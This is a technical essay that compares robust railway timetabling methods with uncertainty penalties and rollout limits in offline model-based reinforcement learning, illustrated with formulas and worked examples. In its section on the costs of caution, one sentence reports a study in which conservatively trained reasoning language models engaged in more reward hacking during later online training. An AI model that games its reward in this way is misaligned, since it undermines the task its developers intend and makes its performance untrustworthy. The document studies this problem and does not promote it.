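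Even if at most one activity runs late on any given day, the planner needs the same timetable as if every activity could run late at once. Each constraint contains only one disturbance, and $U$ includes a day on which that disturbance takes its largest value, $\Delta_{ij}$. The timetable has to be feasible on that day, so the constraint becomes $\pi_j-\pi_i \ge l_{ij}+\Delta_{ij}$. The same argument applies to every other activity.

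A train that makes ten trips, any one of which, but only one, may take three minutes too long, therefore needs 30 minutes of slack, although it never loses more than three. In the two-train timetable from the first section, three-minute margins on the three runs between stations raise the total from 6,480 to 7,320 passenger-minutes. This 13% increase applies every day, including days when nothing goes wrong.

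Goerigk and Schöbel compared several methods on a network the size of Germany's intercity system, with 379 activities in eight hours. The strictly robust timetable has to double every driving and stopping time to guard against any one activity taking twice its minimum time. They conclude that strict robustness is reasonable when all trains may run slightly late together, as in bad weather, but not when a few activities may run very late.

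Many railways use a mild form of strict robustness. Albert (2012) points out in *Evaluation of Robust Timetables* that the common rule of adding 7% to every running time amounts to strict robustness against small disturbances.

### A budget of uncertainty

In 2004, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed limiting how many uncertain quantities take bad values at the same time. Take a constraint $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$ with non-negative $x_j$, in which each coefficient $a_j$ may rise by up to $\hat a_j$. If at most $\Gamma$ coefficients rise, the protected constraint is

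$$\sum_j a_j x_j \;+\; \max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\ \sum_{j\in S}\hat a_j x_j \;\le\; b.$$

$\Gamma$ is the budget of uncertainty. The maximum occurs when the $\Gamma$ most harmful increases happen together. It equals the minimum of $\Gamma z+\sum_j p_j$ subject to $z+p_j\ge\hat a_j x_j$ for all $j$, with $z$ and $p_j$ non-negative, so a linear program remains linear.

Suppose the train with ten trips only has to reach its terminus on time, and each trip independently has a 5% chance of taking three minutes too long.

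| Budget $\Gamma$ | Margin for the whole journey (minutes) | Days on which the margin is too small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 30 | 0% |

Six minutes are enough on almost 99% of days, whereas strict robustness requires 30.

The budget helps here because all ten trips share one constraint. In the model of Goerigk and Schöbel, each trip has its own constraint, so a cap on the number of late trips changes nothing. Albert tested a way around this. He fixed times in advance only at events where lines meet or trains affect each other, and let all the activities in between share a margin. This worked better than the light robustness method described below in a test with one late trip at a time, but the test left out headways. With headways, almost every departure affects another train, so no activities remain to share a margin. Passengers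 also need published times at the stops in between.

### Light robustness

Fischetti and Monaci start from the price instead. In their method, light robustness, the planner first decides how much efficiency to give up and then comes as close to strict robustness as that allows. If $z^*$ is the total travel time of the best nominal timetable and $\alpha$ the acceptable loss, the problem is

$$\begin{aligned}
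\min\ & \sum_{(i,j)}\gamma_{ij}\\
\text{s.t. } & \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}(\pi_j-\pi_i)\le(1+\alpha)\,z^*,\\
& \pi_j-\pi_i\ge l_{ij},\qquad \pi_j-\pi_i+\gamma_{ij}\ge l_{ij}+\Delta_{ij},\qquad \gamma_{ij}\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The variable $\gamma_{ij}$ measures how far an activity falls short of its full margin.

In the two-train example, a loss of 5% allows 324 extra passenger-minutes. Full margins on all three runs would take nine minutes of slack. The run from C to B has the fewest passengers, 80, so the optimizer adds its three minutes first, using 240 passenger-minutes. The remaining 84 allow 0.84 minutes on one of the other runs, leaving the total slack 5.16 minutes short of full margins. Unless the planner adds weights to the objective, the method puts slack where it adds the fewest passenger-minutes, regardless of where trains tend to run late.

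The result also depends on how the planner writes the constraints. If one constraint is in seconds and the others are in minutes, a shortfall in that constraint counts 60 times as much, although the nominal problem is the same. Albert calculated light robust timetables for a German intercity network with 249 stations and tested them on sets of 100 random scenarios. Delays fell most steeply with the first small loss of efficiency, and each further loss reduced them by less.

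### Stochastic programming

Light robustness needs no probabilities. Stochastic programming uses them to weigh likely disturbances more heavily than rare ones. The planner chooses $x$ now, pays its cost $c^{\mathsf T}x$, and later pays $Q(x,\omega)$ to deal with whatever scenario $\omega$ occurs:

$$\min_x\; c^{\mathsf T}x+\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x,\omega)\big].$$

In practice, the planner replaces the expectation with an average over random scenarios. Kroon and colleagues placed the slack on the Dutch corridor in this way. Fischetti and colleagues combine the idea with a limit on lost efficiency. In their full model, each scenario has its own copy $\pi^\omega$ of all event times:

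$$\begin{aligned}
\min\ & \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}\sum_j(\pi_j^\omega-\pi_j)\\
\text{s.t. } & \text{profit}(\pi)\ge(1-\alpha)\,z^*,\qquad \pi_j-\pi_i\ge l_{ij},\\
& \pi_j^\omega-\pi_i^\omega\ge l_{ij}+\delta_{ij}^\omega,\qquad \pi_j^\omega\ge\pi_j .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of scenarios, $\delta_{ij}^\omega$ is the disturbance in scenario $\omega$, and $z^*$ is now the profit of the nominal timetable. A train earns its full profit if it runs exactly as its operator requested, and less if the planner shifts its departure or lengthens its journey. The last constraint stops trains from leaving early. With 50 scenarios, the model has 51 times for every event, which makes it slow to solve.

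### Four methods on Italian railway lines

Fischetti and colleagues compared this full model with three faster ones on four lines of the Italian operator Trenitalia. The lines had 17 to 48 stations and 33 to 127 trains, all running in one direction. The researchers worked in three stages.

1. **Nominal solution.** A fast heuristic finds a profitable timetable without considering disturbances. Its order of trains then stays fixed.
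2. **Robustness training.** One of the four methods moves the event times to make room for slack, within the allowed loss of profit. The researchers borrowed the word "training" from AI.
3. **Validation.** A separate program runs the finished timetable through 500 random scenarios and adds up the delays of all arrivals and departures. It never cancels a train or changes the order.

Two of the faster methods use a slim model, which has only one set of event times. It records the part $y_{ij}^\omega$ of each disturbance that the slack fails to absorb:

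$$\min\sum_{\omega}\sum_{(i,j)} v_{ij}\,y_{ij}^\omega\quad\text{s.t.}\quad \pi_j-\pi_i+y_{ij}^\omega\ge l_{ij}+\delta_{ij}^\omega,\quad y_{ij}^\omega\ge0,$$

with the same limits on profit and minimum times. If a 20-minute run has two minutes of slack and loses three minutes, $y$ is one minute. The slim model doesn't follow that minute to later stations. In one version, all weights $v_{ij}$ are equal. In the other, a minute counts more if it arises early in the journey: with five events still to come, it counts six times. Both versions use 400 scenarios. The last method is light robustness with the same early weighting. Its target margins are just large enough to absorb a disturbance half the time, which means one minute where disturbances average 1.44 minutes.

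The table shows the average total delay in validation, in minutes, added up over the four lines.

| Allowed loss of profit | Full model | Slim, equal weights | Slim, early weights | Light robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49,628 | 50,577 | 49,887 | 50,346 |
| 1% | 46,537 | 48,718 | 47,116 | 47,501 |
| 5% | 40,041 | 44,379 | 40,512 | 41,765 |
| 10% | 34,762 | 40,448 | 35,398 | 37,398 |
| 20% | 27,235 | 34,019 | 28,072 | 31,429 |
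| 40% | 18,845 | 25,411 | 19,843 | 23,951 |
| Computing time at 10% | 10,609 s | 862 s | 1,305 s | 3.2 s |

With the full model, giving up 10% of profit cuts delays by 30%. The first percentage point of profit given up removes about 3,100 minutes of delay, but between 20% and 40% each point removes only about 420 minutes. Albert found the same pattern of diminishing returns in Germany.

The slim model with early weights comes within 2% of the full model's delay at a 10% loss and takes an eighth of the time. Light robustness leaves 8% more delay than the full model but finishes in about three seconds instead of three hours. The gap in delay grows when the planner can add more slack, because once the margins reach their targets, the objective doesn't determine where the remaining slack should go. Equal weights do worst at every level. Spreading slack in proportion to running time, tried on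 one line, gave similar results to equal weights.

Letting the light robustness method change the order of trains improved robustness by at most 4.3%. The choice of nominal timetable mattered more. On one line, starting from a timetable that was 4.5% less profitable reduced robustness by 13.9% at an allowed loss of 10%.

Separate validation makes the comparison between the methods fair, but all of them share the validation's assumptions. Fischetti and colleagues had no detailed records of where Italian trains lose time, so they spread each train's random delay along the line roughly in proportion to distance. If most delays arise at two busy stations, all four methods put much of their slack in the wrong place.

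### Penalties for uncertain predictions

The corresponding methods in AI come mainly from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try anything out. Two methods from 2020 set the pattern. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* writes the new reward as

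$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ is the model's uncertainty about action $a$ in state $s$, usually the disagreement among several models, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*MOPO* comes with a guarantee, and a simplified version of the argument shows what it depends on. Let $J(\pi)$ be the real return of policy $\pi$, $\hat J(\pi)$ the return in the model, and $P(\pi)$ the total penalty the policy collects in the model. Assume that the penalty always covers the error, so that $|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le P(\pi)$ for every policy. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized return, then for any other policy $\pi$

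$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)-P(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi)-P(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi)-2P(\pi).$$

The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is certain. But the first inequality applies the assumption to $\hat\pi$, the policy the search selected, so the uncertainty estimate must be right about that policy, not just about most policies.

*MOReL* (2020) draws a sharp line instead. It divides all pairs of states and actions into known and unknown ones and adds a state called HALT that the agent can never leave:

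$$\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{HALT with certainty} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s=\text{HALT},\\ \text{the learned prediction} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a state-action pair counts as unknown if the predictions of several models differ by more than a threshold. Unknown pairs have a reward of $-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is large.

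Both constructions are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the *MOPO* penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the absorbing state but ends the rollout there, with zero reward from then on. When rewards can be negative, a planner may score better by entering an unknown region than by reaching the goal. If every step loses a point and the goal is ten steps away, entering an unknown region avoids losing ten points, so the planner will choose it unless the designer sets the final reward low enough.

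The strength of the penalty is harder to choose than a margin in minutes. *UNIQ* (2026) points out that the scale of disagreement depends on the task, so the same $\lambda$ can cripple planning in one task and have almost no effect in another. It therefore rescales disagreement with conformal calibration, a family of methods that use errors on held-out data to set a safety margin. The usual guarantee for these methods requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones, and plans selected by a long search may not.

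### Worst-case models and randomized simulators

Strict robustness has a direct counterpart in AI. A robust decision process assumes that reality is one of a set $\mathcal M$ of models compatible with the data, and looks for the policy that does best in the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in\mathcal M} J(\pi,m).$$

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, describe uncertainty penalties as a softer version of this objective. They instead replace its minimum with an average over the plausible models, $\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_m[J(\pi,m)]$, which corresponds to stochastic programming.

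Randomized simulators use the same average, except that people choose the range of models. A developer might draw the friction of the floor at random between 0.2 and 0.8 and train one policy for all these floors. The range corresponds to $\Delta_{ij}$ in a timetable, and a range that is too wide makes the policy too cautious. A robot that has to be able to stop within one metre can drive at almost 4 metres per second if the friction coefficient is 0.8, but only about 2 if it is 0.2. If it can't tell the floors apart and must never overshoot, it has to stay at the lower speed on both. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe finding ranges that are wide enough but not too wide as generally tedious.

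A policy that can recognize the type of floor avoids this drawback. Khan and Šiljak cite a method that estimates friction, payload and terrain from about half a second of a walking robot's recent movements and adjusts the controller to match. They expect that varying the friction in the training data would very likely fix their models' failure to account for slippery floors. But nothing in training would lead the models to learn about anything else that the data hold constant.

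### Limiting where the planner uses the model

Penalties lower the score of an uncertain plan. Frauenknecht and colleagues, in their position paper of 2026, instead stop the planner from using the model where it is uncertain. They define a certain area,

$$\mathcal E=\{(s,a): u(s,a)<\kappa_1\},$$

and end every rollout that leaves it. Their bound on how far the model can overrate a policy depends on the length of the rollout and on the worst one-step error inside this area. Keeping the area small is therefore an alternative to keeping rollouts short, which can make a planner short-sighted.

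Small errors still add up, so a rollout also ends when its total uncertainty exceeds a second limit, $\kappa_2$. For example, if the limits were 0.5 per step and 3 in total, a rollout with an uncertainty of 0.2 at each step could run for 15 steps, but it would end immediately if the uncertainty at any step reached 0.6.

The rollout method Infoprop separates uncertainty about the model from randomness in the environment. Suppose two models predict that a robot will be at position 4 or at position 6, each with a variance of 1 because the floor is uneven. The usual method picks one of the models at random at every step. This gives the predicted position a variance of 2, half of it due only to the models' disagreement, and that excess grows over a long rollout. Infoprop treats the predictions as two noisy measurements of the same quantity. It estimates a position of 5 with a variance of 1 and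 records the disagreement separately, as information lost by relying on the model.

The one-wheeled racing robot used this method, and the area where its model was certain typically grew as each round of driving added data. The paper also describes a safety filter that replaces a risky action with the closest one that avoids both failures and uncertain areas. The filter reduced failures during learning by a factor of about 100 compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures, but it does not strictly guarantee safety.

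### Errors that the uncertainty estimate misses

Timetable margins and uncertainty penalties have similar formulas, but the risks they cover respond differently to optimization. A timetable margin that covers the disturbances on 99% of days fails on the other 1%, whichever timetable the optimizer chooses, because the choice has almost no effect on how often doors jam. Suppose instead that a world model greatly overrates 1,000 bad plans and the uncertainty estimate flags 990 of them. Picking one of the 1,000 at random would give an unflagged plan 1% of the time, but a planner that searches for the highest penalized score will pick an unflagged plan whenever it finds one.

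The probabilities behind a budget of uncertainty fail for the same reason. Six minutes were enough for ten trips because three or more of them rarely run late on the same day. Similarly, if 5% of a model's single-step predictions are too optimistic, a random ten-step plan seldom contains more than two such errors. But a search can build a plan entirely from steps with these errors, because each one raises the plan's score.

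A stronger penalty doesn't always help. Suppose a good plan has a predicted return of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and a bad plan has a predicted return of 20 and an uncertainty of 0.5. The penalized scores are $10-\lambda$ and $20-0.5\lambda$, so the bad plan scores higher for every positive $\lambda$, by a margin that grows with $\lambda$. The slippery floor studied by Khan and Šiljak produces this combination of larger errors and less disagreement, as do the rollouts that Berger and colleagues saw drift back to familiar states.

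Even when disagreement between models rises with their error, it may not rise enough. When Khan and Šiljak gave their models action sequences unlike those in the training data, the error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large as usual, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. A penalty tuned on ordinary actions would have to be about twice as strong to cover the error on these unusual ones. Planners tend to find unusual actions, as the oversized movements on Wall showed.

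Timetabling has a weaker form of this problem. An optimizer removes slack wherever its scenarios contain few delays, so a disturbance missing from the scenarios can hit an unprotected part of the timetable.

An uncertainty penalty still works if the models disagree about most of the overrated plans. In a comparison by Berger and colleagues, a rollout of a model that predicts measured quantities became unstable after an unfamiliar start, and its uncertainty rose along with its error. New data also help, because an error that the uncertainty estimate missed shows up when the robot acts on it. A penalty can be useful even if it doesn't cover every error, as it was on Wall.

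### What too much caution costs

Excess margin in a railway timetable lengthens journeys and uses up track capacity, but timetable planners can calculate both effects in advance. The losses from caution in an AI planner often go unseen, because nobody finds out what the avoided actions would have achieved.

Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines, repeated 100 times. The data contain only plays on the first machine, which pays out half the time. Their models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second machine, so with a large enough penalty the agent never plays it. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, this cautious agent earns about 50 points instead of 90. An agent that first tries the second machine ten times loses at most five points on average if that machine never pays out. Ni and colleagues also trained an agent without a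 penalty, which did slightly worse than the cautious one when the second machine was bad and much better when it was good. Exploring is riskier for a robot, because a bad experiment can break it, while a bad play on a slot machine loses only one point.

They then built NEUBAY, a full system without penalties, and tested it on 33 datasets from simulated tasks. It roughly matched the leading cautious methods overall and set new records on seven datasets. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, so staying close to it had little value. NEUBAY uses uncertainty only to decide when to stop a rollout, much as Frauenknecht and colleagues do. Its rollouts often run for 64 to 512 steps. Long rollouts helped because the system adds a learned estimate of all later rewards at the end of each rollout, and this estimate tends to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate has a weight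 of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. Short rollouts limit model error, but here they led to severe overestimation.

Penalties can also discourage the task itself. In Khan and Šiljak's experiments, disagreement rose with the distance the block moved (rank correlation 0.57). Some of this increase is justified, because a moving block is harder to predict. But the task is to push the block, and a strong penalty would favour plans that leave it alone.

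Caution can also cause problems if training continues in the real environment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that penalties may then restrict exploration. Its method trains a set of policies with different degrees of caution and chooses among them depending on the state. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, in language models trained to reason, more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking during later online training. The errors in that study were in a learned reward rather than in predicted dynamics.

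Light robustness limits how much performance is given up for robustness, because the planner sets the acceptable loss first. The limit is safe in timetabling because $z^*$ is the planned travel time, which is calculated by subtracting published times. In a learned world model, the corresponding number is the highest predicted return, which is the prediction most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI planner accepts a 10% loss of predicted return and chooses the least uncertain plan within that limit. The best real plan is worth 40 points, which the model predicts correctly, but the model overrates a useless plan at 100. The limit then requires a predicted return of at least 90, so the planner has to choose the useless plan, however uncertain its prediction is.

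## Plans designed to be repaired in operation

Slack and uncertainty penalties make a plan less likely to fail. Because some plans will still go wrong, a planner can also check beforehand that a small repair will be enough. Railway dispatchers make such repairs every day by holding trains and breaking connections. AI planners that replan also repair their plans as they go, but replanning alone doesn't guarantee that a repair exists.

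### Choosing a timetable together with its repair

Liebchen and colleagues build the repair into the optimization, in a method they call recoverable robustness. Given the likely scenarios and the permitted recovery procedures, the planner chooses a plan and a procedure together:

$$\min_{x\in P,\ A\in\mathcal A} f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A(x,s)\in P_s\ \text{ for every scenario } s\in S.$$

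Here $f(x)$ is the cost of plan $x$, $P$ is the set of plans that work on a normal day, and $P_s$ is the set of acceptable outcomes in scenario $s$. The procedure $A$ takes the plan and the scenario and returns a repaired plan. If the only permitted procedure leaves the plan unchanged, the method reduces to strict robustness.

In a timetable, dispatchers have two basic means of repair: they can delay an event or break a connection. Let $\pi^s$ be the repaired timetable in scenario $s$, and let $x^s_{ij}$ be 1 if the dispatcher breaks the connection from event $i$ to event $j$ and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

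$$\begin{aligned}
\min\ & \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}(\pi_j-\pi_i)+g_1\lambda_1+g_2\lambda_2+g_3\lambda_3\\
\text{s.t. } & \pi_j-\pi_i\ge l_{ij} && \text{for every activity,}\\
& \pi^s_j-\pi^s_i\ge l_{ij}+d^s_{ij} && \text{for every run and stop,}\\
& \pi^s_j-\pi^s_i+M x^s_{ij}\ge l_{ij} && \text{for every transfer,}\\
& \pi^s_i\ge\pi_i && \text{for every departure,}\\
& \pi^s_i-\pi_i\le\lambda_2 && \text{for every arrival,}\\
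& \sum_i n_i(\pi^s_i-\pi_i)\le\lambda_1,\qquad \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}x^s_{ij}\le\lambda_3.
\end{aligned}$$

All constraints after the first apply in every scenario. $M$ is large enough that a broken connection no longer restricts the departure. No train may leave early, because passengers rely on the published times. The cap $\lambda_1$ limits the total delay of all passengers, where $n_i$ passengers end their journey at arrival $i$; $\lambda_2$ limits the delay of any single arrival; and $\lambda_3$ limits the number of passengers who miss a connection. The planner can fix the caps in advance or give them weights $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ in the objective and let the optimizer choose their values.

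The two-train timetable from the first section shows the drawback of a cap. Suppose at most one of the three runs between stations takes three minutes too long, and the connection at B must hold.

| Longest permitted delay (minutes) | Slack on each run (minutes) | Total planned travel time (passenger-minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6,480 |
| 2 | 1 | 6,760 |
| 1 | 2 | 7,040 |
| 0 | 3 | 7,320 |

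The last row is the strictly robust timetable. Accepting delays of up to two minutes saves two thirds of its extra travel time.

If three minutes may be lost anywhere in the network, the planner only has to check the cases in which all three are lost on a single run. Suppose train 1 loses two minutes on the way to B and train 2 loses one minute on the way to D. This scenario is a weighted average of one in which train 1 loses all three minutes, with weight two thirds, and one in which train 2 does, with weight one third. Averaging the repaired timetables for those two cases with the same weights gives a valid repair, and its delays stay within the caps because they are averages of delays that do. *A Model for Finding Recoverable Robust Periodic Timetables* (Grafe and Schöbel, 2022) uses this argument for timetables that repeat every hour. The argument no longer works once dispatchers may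 break connections, because a connection must be either kept or broken, and an average of two repairs could leave it partly broken.

For a network with 379 activities, like the German one in the previous section, the planner needs to check only 379 scenarios. If two activities can take the full extra time on the same day, the number rises to 71,631. Liebchen and colleagues therefore recommend the approach only when very few large disturbances can coincide.

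### Dispatchers don't know what will happen next

The formulation above lets the repaired timetable depend on the whole scenario, including disturbances that have not happened yet. A real dispatcher can use only what is known at the time. Liebchen and colleagues call a recovery procedure with this restriction non-anticipative.

Suppose train 1 is three minutes late at B, and 40 of its passengers want to change to train 2. Another 50 passengers are already on train 2 and have to change at D, where they have three minutes to spare. If train 2 leaves B on time, the 40 miss their connection. If it waits for them, the 50 have no time to spare at D, and any further delay makes them miss theirs.

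| Decision at B | Passengers stranded if the run to D goes well | Passengers stranded if train 2 loses another minute |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 50 |
| Leave on time | 40 | 40 |

If both outcomes are equally likely, a dispatcher who knew the future would wait only when the run to D goes well, stranding 20 passengers on average. The best a real dispatcher can do is always wait, which strands 25 on average. A model that allows such foresight is a relaxation of the real problem, which is why Kroon and colleagues left dispatchers out of their simulations.

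Adding the restriction makes the problem much harder. Berger, Hoffmann and colleagues prove in *Online railway delay management* that a simple version is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most researchers believe that it also contains harder problems.

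The proof turns a logical game into a timetable. Two players take turns setting variables to true or false, the first trying to make a given formula true and the second trying to make it false. In the timetable, each variable is a train, which is on time if the variable is true and late if it is false. The dispatcher controls which of the first player's trains are late, and disturbances determine which of the second player's are. The connections between trains encode the formula. The dispatcher can keep delays and missed connections within a fixed limit, whatever disturbances occur, if and only if the first player can force a win. Deciding which player can force a win in such games is PSPACE-hard, so delay management is too.

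If PSPACE is larger than NP, planners have no quick way even to check whether a given strategy always stays within the budget. But the proof concerns the worst case and uses timetables built for the purpose, so ordinary timetables may be easier.

### Fixed waiting rules

Liebchen and colleagues make the problem manageable by restricting dispatchers to fixed waiting rules. For each pair of train types, the rule sets the longest time $m$ that one train waits for the other. Let $j$ be a departure, $k$ the arrival of the same train, and $i$ the arrival of the train that brings the transferring passengers. The departure then takes place at

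$$\pi^s_j=\max\Big\{\pi_j,\ \ \pi^s_k+l_{kj}+d^s_{kj},\ \ \min\{\pi^s_i+l_{ij},\ \pi_j+m\}\Big\}.$$

With $m = 5$, train 2 waits at B until 8:27 if train 1 is three minutes late, and everyone makes the connection. If train 1 is 12 minutes late, its passengers can't board until 8:36. Train 2 still waits the full five minutes, then leaves at 8:29 without them. Liebchen and colleagues acknowledge that real dispatchers would be more sensible. But a dispatcher can apply the rule at once, without knowing the future, and passengers can understand it.

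The optimizer can choose the waiting times along with the timetable, which matters because each affects the other. In an example from the same paper, passengers change from local train A to local train B, and from B to high-speed train C. Local trains wait up to seven minutes for each other, but C waits only two. If A is late and B waits the full seven minutes, B's passengers may miss C. The planner could change the waiting times, by making C wait longer or stopping B from waiting for A, or change the timetable, by adding five minutes of slack to the connection between B and C.

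Dispatchers probably do better with flexible strategies than with fixed rules. *Rules of thumb* (Bauer and Schöbel, 2014) compared several practical strategies for dispatchers who don't know about later delays, and the most promising one combined simulation with learning. But more flexible strategies are harder to include in the planning problem, because the planner has to know how dispatchers will react to each timetable.

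### Platforms at Palermo Centrale

Liebchen and colleagues report an application to the Italian station Palermo Centrale. The timetable was fixed, and the planner had to assign each train a track and a route in and out. A late train can hold up any train that needs the same track or a conflicting route. Changing the assignment can therefore limit the spread of delays without changing anyone's planned journey time.

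The standard method first assigns tracks to as many trains as possible, then uses a rule of thumb that discourages trains from using conflicting routes shortly after one another. The recoverable method replaces this rule with the exact objective of minimizing the largest delay that a limited disturbance can pass on to other trains. The table compares the two methods in seven time windows.

| Time window | Trains left without a track | Maximum propagated delay, standard method (minutes) | Maximum propagated delay, recoverable method (minutes) | Reduction | Computing time, recoverable method |
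|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–7:30 | 0 | 646 | 479 | 26% | 46 s |
| 7:30–9:00 | 2 | 729 | 579 | 21% | 3,826 s |
| 9:00–11:00 | 0 | 487 | 356 | 27% | 143 s |
| 11:00–13:30 | 2 | 591 | 384 | 35% | 228 s |
| 13:30–15:30 | 1 | 710 | 516 | 27% | 2,217 s |
| 15:30–18:00 | 1 | 560 | 480 | 14% | 18 s |
| 18:00–0:00 | 3 | 465 | 378 | 19% | 64 s |

Both methods gave tracks to the same number of trains, so delays fell without any loss of capacity. The main drawback was longer computing time, compared with at most 11 seconds for the standard method. Liebchen and colleagues also mention a reduction of almost 50%, which doesn't match any of these windows. That figure may come from another station, because the original study, *Recovery-Robust Platforming by Network Buffering* (Caprara, Galli and colleagues, 2009), covered two.

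The delays in the table are calculated worst cases, which the recoverable method minimizes, so the standard method could not do better on this measure. The size of the gap is still informative, but it doesn't show how much less delay passengers at Palermo would experience.

### The price of recoverability

Preparing for repairs usually makes a plan more expensive. Cacchiani, Caprara and colleagues (2008), in *Recoverable Robustness for Railway Rolling Stock Planning*, measure this with the price of recoverability:

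$$\text{PoR}=\frac{\min_{x,A}\ \big[f(x)+\text{cost of the worst repair}\big]}{\min_x f(x)}.$$

This ratio is hard to compute because the planner has to search over all permitted recovery procedures. The paper instead assumes an ideal procedure that always finds the best repair. No real procedure can do better, so the result is a lower limit on the ratio.

*Railway Rolling Stock Planning* (Cacchiani, Caprara and colleagues, 2012) gives enough figures to estimate what the operator of a Dutch intercity line would give up to make its plan easier to repair. The line runs from Den Helder through Amsterdam to Nijmegen and has about 400 trips a day and 35 trainsets. In each disruption, part of the line closes for several hours, and the operator receives an adjusted timetable and has to reassign its trainsets for the rest of the day. A repair incurs a penalty of 1,000,000 points for every additional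 trip cancelled for lack of a trainset, 20,000 for every trainset missing or left over at a station in the evening, and 10,000 for every unplanned coupling or uncoupling.

The researchers optimized the plan for 28 disruptions, then tested it on 3,500 random ones.

| | Cheapest plan | Recoverable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Planned cost (points) | 737,490 | 742,414 |
| Disruptions with no additional cancellations | 51% | 96% |
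| Average number of additional cancellations | 1.25 | 0.04 |
| Largest number of additional cancellations | 13 | 1 |
| Average cost of other repairs (points) | 269,000 | 29,000 |

(The average of 1.25 follows from the published distribution, although the text of the paper puts it at about 1.5.)

The planned cost rose by only 0.7%. The worst repair among the 28 disruptions added 70,000 points, bringing the total to 812,414, or 1.10 times the cost of the cheapest plan. No plan could have a total below 781,296, or 1.06 times that cost, according to the paper's calculations, so the price of recoverability for these disruptions is between 1.06 and 1.10.

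This ratio overstates the penalty for recoverability because it compares the recoverable plan during a disruption with the lowest-penalty plan when nothing goes wrong. In the worst disruption, repairing the lowest-penalty plan added more than 13 million points.

Much of the recoverable plan's improvement came from spreading the reserve trainsets along the line. The cheapest plan kept them all at the southern end, since their location makes no difference on a normal day. When the line closed in the middle, the north ran out of trains. Spreading the reserves in the cheapest plan, with no other changes, eliminated almost all of the additional cancellations but left the other repair costs about the same. Reducing those also required changing which trainsets ran together and where staff coupled them.

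The study assumes that the operator knows at the start of a closure how long it will last, which the researchers call a strong assumption. It holds in all 3,500 test disruptions, so the test can't show how much harder repairs become when a closure lasts longer than expected.

### Repairing a timetable that repeats every hour

A cyclic timetable repeats at a fixed interval, but the delays usually differ each time. A door that jams at 8:07 will probably work at 9:07. *Finding Robust Periodic Timetables by Integrating Delay Management* (Pätzold, 2019) simplifies the problem by assuming that every repetition of a train has the same initial delay and that dispatchers respond the same way each time. *Recoverable Robust Periodic Timetabling in Public Transport* (Grafe, 2024) drops these assumptions. The published timetable still repeats, but the paper models every train over several hours and repairs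 the timetable separately for each delay scenario.

Grafe compared the resulting timetables with ordinary ones on a small test network, using 10 to 35 scenarios. Planned travel time rose by at most 0.6%, while the worst-case delay fell by 12% to 27%. With more and larger disturbances (up to 15 minutes), planned travel time rose by 1.4% to 1.7% and the worst-case delay fell by 16% to 18%. Passengers spend far more time travelling than waiting for late trains, so the sum of travel time and worst-case delay fell by only 1% to 4%.

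An ordinary timetable for this network took about a second to compute, but a recoverable one took up to 42 minutes. Grafe concludes that large networks will need approximate methods. The model also assumes that dispatchers know each scenario in full before they react, so real delays would probably be longer than those it calculates. Grafe proposes fixed waiting rules as one simplification for future work, and these would also remove the dispatchers' foresight.

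### Replanning and recursive feasibility

*Recovery-to-optimality* (Goerigk and Schöbel, 2014) proposes a variant in which the repair must produce the best possible plan for the new situation with little change to the original plan. An AI planner that replans also looks for the best plan from its current state, but nothing limits how much the new plan differs from the old one or guarantees that an acceptable new plan exists.

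Suppose a cart is heading for the edge of a loading platform, and its speed, in metres per step, can change by at most 1 each step. The planner looks two steps ahead and tries to cover as much distance as possible without going over the edge. At 10 metres from the edge and a speed of 4, the best plan is to move 5 metres and then another 5. This plan is within the rules, but after the first move the cart is 5 metres from the edge at a speed of 5, and the planner can't find another two-step plan that keeps it on the platform. Even if the cart brakes as hard as it can, it will move 4 metres and then 3, and fall off.

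This can't happen if the replanning method is recursively feasible, meaning that whenever the current planning problem has a solution, so does the next one. The usual way to guarantee this is to add a condition that the plan's final state must meet. Here, the cart must still be able to stop in time from that state. It needs $3+2+1=6$ metres to stop from a speed of 4, and $2+1=3$ metres from a speed of 3. The best plan is now to move 4 metres and then 3, which leaves exactly the 3 metres the cart needs to stop.

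The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let the current plan be $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{H-1}$, and let $b$ be an action that keeps the cart able to stop after the plan ends, such as braking. Once the cart has carried out $a_0$, the sequence

$$a_1,\ a_2,\ \dots,\ a_{H-1},\ b$$

is a valid plan for the next step. The planner may find a better one, but it always has this one to fall back on.

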